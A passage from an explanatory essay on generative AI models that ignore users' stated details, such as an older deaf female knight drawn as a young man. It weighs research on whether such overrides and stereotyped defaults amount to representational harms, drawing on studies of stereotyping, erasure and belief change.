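| Unmarried at the end | "On the last page she is unmarried and planning another quest" | None, because a portrait can't show this |

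After the first draft, the user should check each detail separately instead of asking the model to improve the story. Useful feedback would be "The hearing aid disappears after the second scene, and the last page implies that she marries the prince." For a long story, it makes sense to check each chapter before asking for the next, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later chapters.

Height, build and the absence of a helmet depend on the portrait's broad layout, which settles early, so the user should first choose a picture that gets these right, even if the hearing aid is missing. An edit can then add the hearing aid and correct the face. The horse gives a scale for her height without adding a second person who might end up with her grey hair.

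If 20 pictures from the same prompt all wrongly show a young man, and the attempts are independent, the chance of any one picture matching the prompt is probably below about 14%. Changing the prompt or starting from a reference picture is then a better use of time than making another 20.

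## When an ignored request is a representational harm

A user who needs 20 attempts to get the knight they described loses time. If people who ask for characters from certain groups regularly need more attempts than everyone else, the failures may also harm those groups. Researchers would call this a *representational harm*, which comes from how a system portrays a group or from leaving the group out, rather than from denying anyone a job, loan or service.

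### Where the concept comes from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative harms from representational harms in 2017. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, presented both that year in a keynote talk, which Gizmodo covered. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) summarizes allocative harms as those that occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from some people.

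For some years, researchers focused much more on allocative harms than on representational ones. Engelmann and Susser (2026) explain in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that most AI systems of concern made predictions about matters such as loans and parole, and that loans are easier to count than portrayals are to measure. Generative models made representational harms more urgent because portraying things is most of what these models do.

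Later work divided representational harm into types. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study by Katzman and colleagues of programs that label photographs, lists stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying social groups. Reifying means treating a group's boundaries as natural and fixed. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) also includes denying people the opportunity to self-identify, which happens when a system assigns them an identity without their consent. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds alienation.

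Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, clarified this list by separating a system's behaviour from its effects. They define the harm as the strengthening of an unjust social hierarchy and identify three kinds of behaviour that cause it.

| Behaviour | Definition, simplified | Example in the knight's tale |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Treats a group's members as alike, different from other people, and more authentic if they have a certain trait | The narrator explains that real women of sixty prefer to stay by the fire |
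| Demeaning | Lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership | The narrator calls people with hearing aids a burden on the court |
| Erasure | Ignores differences that matter socially, or fails to recognise a group | The knight is a young man with perfect hearing |

Corvi and colleagues treat denial of self-identification as an effect of sorting people into groups, not as a fourth behaviour. This denial matters most when users ask for pictures of themselves. If a Black woman describes herself and gets a picture of a white woman, the system has replaced her identity. The knight is invented, so no real person has lost the chance to say who they are.

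Under these definitions, drawing a man when asked for "a woman mover" erases women from the job and repeats a stereotype about who does it. But the framework covers only language, and Corvi and colleagues expect it to need some adaptation for other media.

A model can also follow the prompt and still do harm. *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for disability harms in language models, covers responses that ignore a disability where it is relevant and responses that frame it through pity or glorification. If the knight's hearing aid appears only so that the court can admire her courage, the tale keeps the stated detail but glorifies her disability.

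### An argument that overrides cause harm

Several claims in this literature combine into an argument:

1. Some users must work harder than others to get people like themselves depicted.
2. The extra work follows social stereotypes.
3. Repeated portrayals affect what people believe about a group.
4. Therefore, overrides cause harm even when the user rejects the output.

The first two premises are about the effort the user has already made by the time they get an acceptable picture. The third is about beliefs, which the pictures can change only if somebody sees them.

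### Who has to work harder

Some users report extra work. A participant in the user study for *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), a tool for changing the demographics of generated pictures, had previously been unable to depict themselves and their friends well. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) advises users to keep revising their prompts, but calls this an "inequitable burden on marginalized users".

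Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users about pictures generated from prompts naming their own gender or nationality, such as "a woman from Egypt". The people who described the most harm belonged to marginalised groups, including non-binary people and people of colour in the United States. Because the prompts were fixed, the interviews document dissatisfaction but don't show how many attempts each person would have needed to get a satisfactory picture.

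In the same study, 133 other people chose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and ranked them by how well they matched their expectations. The picture that most often came near the top was only 40th in similarity to the rest of the set. Another picture was the third most typical of the model's output, yet 55 of the 74 people who chose it put it in the bottom two rows. This shows a gap between the model's typical output and what users expected, but it is a gap in defaults, not an ignored request, because the prompt gave no details about the person.

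The best numbers for stated details come from IMPLICIT-Bench. If every request succeeded at the average rate Dai and colleagues measured for its type, Qwen-Image's users would need about 1.4 attempts for a stereotype request and 2.1 for an anti-stereotype one. But these averages understate the difficulty of requests like the one for a woman mover, which failed every time.

In text, the extra work can be knowing how to write the prompt. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open language models write self-descriptions for people of 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters got flatter and more stereotyped descriptions. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the responses for Hispanic characters were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups.

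Writing "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or conveying the character's identity through interview answers, reduced the stereotyping. A user who doesn't know this gets a more stereotyped character. This stereotyping supports the idea that some groups are harder to portray well, though it isn't an override, because the character was still Hispanic.

The first premise is therefore plausible, but the evidence is about requests rather than the people making them, and anyone can ask for a woman mover. A direct test would recruit users from different groups, ask each to generate a picture of someone like themselves, and count how many attempts each one needs.

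### Whether the extra work follows stereotypes

In the scenes IMPLICIT-Bench covers, Qwen-Image overrode far more requests where its stereotyped default was strong, which supports the second premise. The researchers deliberately chose scenes with stereotyped defaults, so the benchmark can't show what share of the extra work overall follows stereotypes.

The extra work of correcting a stereotyped image also doesn't always fall on a disadvantaged group. In the benchmark's sprinting scene, for example, the stereotype is a Black runner. If the model drew a Black runner against instructions, a white runner who wanted a portrait would have to do that work. The failure could still harm Black people by repeating a narrow idea of what they are good at.

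A picture can therefore harm a different group from the one it leaves out, so counting the missing people is not enough to establish who is worse off. In the doctors experiment, Midjourney replaced the sick white children with Black ones, and the pictures repeated a familiar image of African misery.

### Whether portrayals change beliefs

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested the third premise in four survey experiments, which they preregistered by recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants in the United States looked at six generated faces, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw faces from the image model SDXL that all fitted a stereotype, and others saw a more varied, "inclusive" set from modified versions of the model. For each question, another 135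 people gave an estimate without seeing any faces.

| Percentage to estimate | Stereotyped set | Inclusive set | Effect of stereotyped set | Effect of inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists in the US who are white | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | Not significant | Lower estimates |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors in the US who are men | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |
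| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six men with beards | Men with varied facial hair | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |

Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures, instead of AI, made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that a few pictures can change an estimate made moments later, but weaker evidence about lasting beliefs. Participants had just answered questions about six faces, so some may have treated the faces as a hint. AlDahoul and colleagues also count a lower estimate as less biased without checking whether it is more accurate. Only one in six chefs in the inclusive set was white, far below the white share of the US population, so those pictures could have moved some estimates away from the truth.

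Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect with a different task. They asked 100 people to choose repeatedly which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. The participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

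The effect appeared again in a follow-up experiment, but Glickman and Sharot don't know how long it lasts. Neither study measured how participants treated anyone afterwards. The third premise therefore has solid support for immediate judgements, but extending it to lasting effects or to how people treat others is extrapolation.

### If the user rejects the picture

Rejecting a picture keeps it out of circulation, but the user has already seen it. Someone who gets four male movers before the first woman has looked at four stereotyped pictures, probably for longer than 1.5 seconds each. However, the user knows those four are mistakes, and neither experiment tested whether that knowledge protects people. Labeling a picture as AI-made doesn't mark it as wrong. Researchers could test the effect of that knowledge by showing participants failed pictures with the prompts that produced them.

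Corvi and colleagues give a different reason to count rejected output. They argue that a harmful hierarchy becomes more entrenched as soon as the system generates the text. This is hard to accept for output that nobody reads. If a program generates 16 knights and deletes 15 before the user sees them, it's unclear how the deleted ones could affect anybody's standing.

The lost effort is a better reason because it doesn't depend on what the user believes afterwards. A group whose members get worse results from the same tool has a complaint even if no stereotyped picture remains. Researchers often classify this as a *quality-of-service* harm. Engelmann and Susser suggest that poor service can also lower a group's standing, so quality-of-service and representational harms overlap.

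Both reasons apply more to patterns than to single pictures. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) makes the same point about stereotyping and erasure, whose effects are clearer across many outputs than in any one. Even rare overrides can add up to many pictures. At OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week, if one request in a thousand went against a stereotype and a tenth of those failed (both invented figures), there would be 400,000 overrides a week.

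### Harm by default

Many representational harms occur without overriding a stated detail. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the pictures an image model made for "a person with a disability". Most disabled people don't use wheelchairs, so the pictures leave out most of the group, but none of them contradicts the prompt.

When a prompt asks only for a disabled person and the model draws a wheelchair user, the developer can argue that the prompt was vague, the model had to draw something, and a wheelchair makes the disability visible. That is a reasonable defence of one picture, but a weak one if the model makes the same choice a thousand times. It no longer applies when the user asks for a disabled person standing with a cane and still gets a wheelchair.

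When a model overrides an explicit request, the user also has a complaint, because they asked for a particular person and did not get them. We can see that something went wrong without deciding what a fair range of pictures would be. If the prompt leaves the detail open and the model uses its default, the complaint belongs mainly to the group that the model keeps portraying in one way.

The developer can still say the model is bad at unusual combinations in general. That may be true, and it affects how to fix the problem, but the user gets the same wrong picture either way. This explanation would weaken the second premise only if the model failed about as often on unusual requests that have nothing to do with social groups.

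Defaults could still do more harm overall, because they affect every prompt that leaves an attribute unspecified. Failure is easier to prove with an override, but overrides aren't necessarily more common or more damaging.

### Fierce dragons and other frustrations

Suppose a user asks for a gentle dragon that is afraid of fire, and the model writes a fierce one that burns down a village. This override may infuriate a writer whose whole plot depends on the dragon's fear. But Corvi and colleagues tie representational harm to hierarchies among people, most often those of race, gender, sexuality, age, class, disability or religion, and a fierce dragon normally doesn't affect any of them.

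The same is true of the case where Sudowrite kept adding neighbours to the user's empty town. It performed badly, but it didn't misrepresent a group.

Two of the changes to the knight's story are representational harms. Turning her into a young man removes an older woman from a role that older women rarely get, and dropping her hearing aid removes a disabled character. Marrying her off on the last page is less clear, because weddings are a genre convention and a male knight might get one too. If models marry off heroines against instructions more often than heroes, the error also implies that women's lives are for marriage. One tale can't show whether models do this, but counting the unwanted weddings in a few hundred tales about heroines and a few hundred about heroes could.

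Some invented creatures stand in for real people. If a dragon speaks with a recognisable accent and represents an immigrant minority, making it violent despite the writer's instructions could be harmful.

### Whether defaults reflect real frequencies

Most movers are men, which is a serious argument that a model is being accurate when it draws a man for a prompt that doesn't specify gender. The argument hardly applies when the user asks for a woman mover, because that request doesn't depend on how common women movers are.

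Even when a prompt leaves race and gender unspecified, the claim that a model's defaults are accurate is often wrong. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated people with US census figures for their occupation, surname or location. Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. In the study by Glickman and Sharot, 85% of the financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion were white men, but men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

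The models were fairly accurate for software developers and very close to the census figures for surnames such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. The training data doesn't consistently explain the errors. AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women in a sample of face pictures from SDXL's training data, but 65% of the people SDXL drew for "a person" were men. For race the difference went the other way, with white people making up 63% of the sample but 47% of SDXL's pictures.

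Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy is the wrong test. An older study found that image searches returned mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse", which roughly matched the US workforce at the time. Engelmann and Susser think such results can still help keep women in lower-status jobs. They instead propose judging social arrangements by political theorist Nancy Fraser's standard of *participatory parity*, meaning whether the arrangements let all adults deal with one another as peers.

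This standard explains why an accurate picture can do harm, but it doesn't determine how many women should appear among a hundred doctors. Engelmann and Susser accept that there are reasonable arguments against deliberately inaccurate results and want the public to decide. For a medical textbook or a documentary, many people would probably prefer the real proportions.

### Corrections that misrepresent

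Attempts to fix a stereotype can create a new misrepresentation, as when Gemini generated racially varied Nazi soldiers. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) suggests that this is now the less common mistake. Most of the image models tested avoided adding people who didn't fit the prompt, but they still showed too little variety where variety was appropriate. They did better when the prompt stated the attribute, such as gender in "firewoman".

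Deciding what a correction should aim for is harder. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) criticises existing methods for usually assuming one fixed idea of fair representation. Engelmann and Susser add that somebody has to decide who speaks for a group, and that any official depiction of a culture hides disagreements among its members.

Correcting an override avoids most of this problem because the user has already specified what to depict. The problem returns with the details the user left out. A model that reliably draws a Hispanic woman when asked must still choose her clothes, home and expression. The results from Lutz and colleagues suggest that naming the group can make those choices more stereotyped.

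### Requests for demeaning pictures

Following requests more closely would also help people who want pictures that humiliate others. Nancy Fraser's standard gives a reason to treat their requests differently, because it rejects any claim to recognition that would subordinate somebody else. Under that standard, a user who wants a demeaning picture of a minority can't complain of unfair treatment as a user who wants a picture of a woman working as a mover can.

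The standard is hard to apply. The same prompt for a picture of a Black man in a prison cell might be used to illustrate an article about wrongful convictions or a racist joke. Engelmann and Susser stress that no metric can settle such cases. A filter can't reliably distinguish them, so it will sometimes block requests made for good reasons.

Overrides are a poor safeguard. Where Qwen-Image's default is strong, someone who wants the stereotyped picture can almost always get it, so the current failures mostly obstruct users who want something else. The objection is stronger for insulting scenes that a model seldom gets right today because they are unusual. If models got better at combining requested details, those scenes would be easier to produce, and developers would have to rely on filters to block them.

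### What a technical fix leaves in place

In *The elephant in the room* (2024), Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues doubt that better models would solve the underlying problem. When they asked Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa", one of the pictures showed an elephant as the doctor. They see this as a predictable result of more than a century of pictures of Africa, including colonial images, charity appeals, safari advertising and *The Lion King*. Delta Airlines made a similar mistake without an image generator in 2014, when it used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes.

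They call repairing datasets and algorithms a short-term, "comforting" solution that could hide the millions of real photographs behind the generated ones. They would rather see investment in photojournalism by local people and, ultimately, healthcare systems that don't need such pictures to raise money. Organisations including the World Health Organization and Amnesty International have already used generated images in their communications.

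The article is a commentary and doesn't test whether technical fixes make people less willing to deal with the original photographs. People could also improve the models and deal with the photographs at the same time. A Ghanaian doctor who wants a picture of herself treating a white patient would benefit from a better model now, even if charity photography doesn't change.

But Alenichev and colleagues are right that compliance has limits. A model that followed every stated detail would draw that doctor correctly, but it could still draw white saviours for everyone who typed only "doctors help children in Africa". Compliance also wouldn't remove the photographs already in circulation, which future models may learn from.
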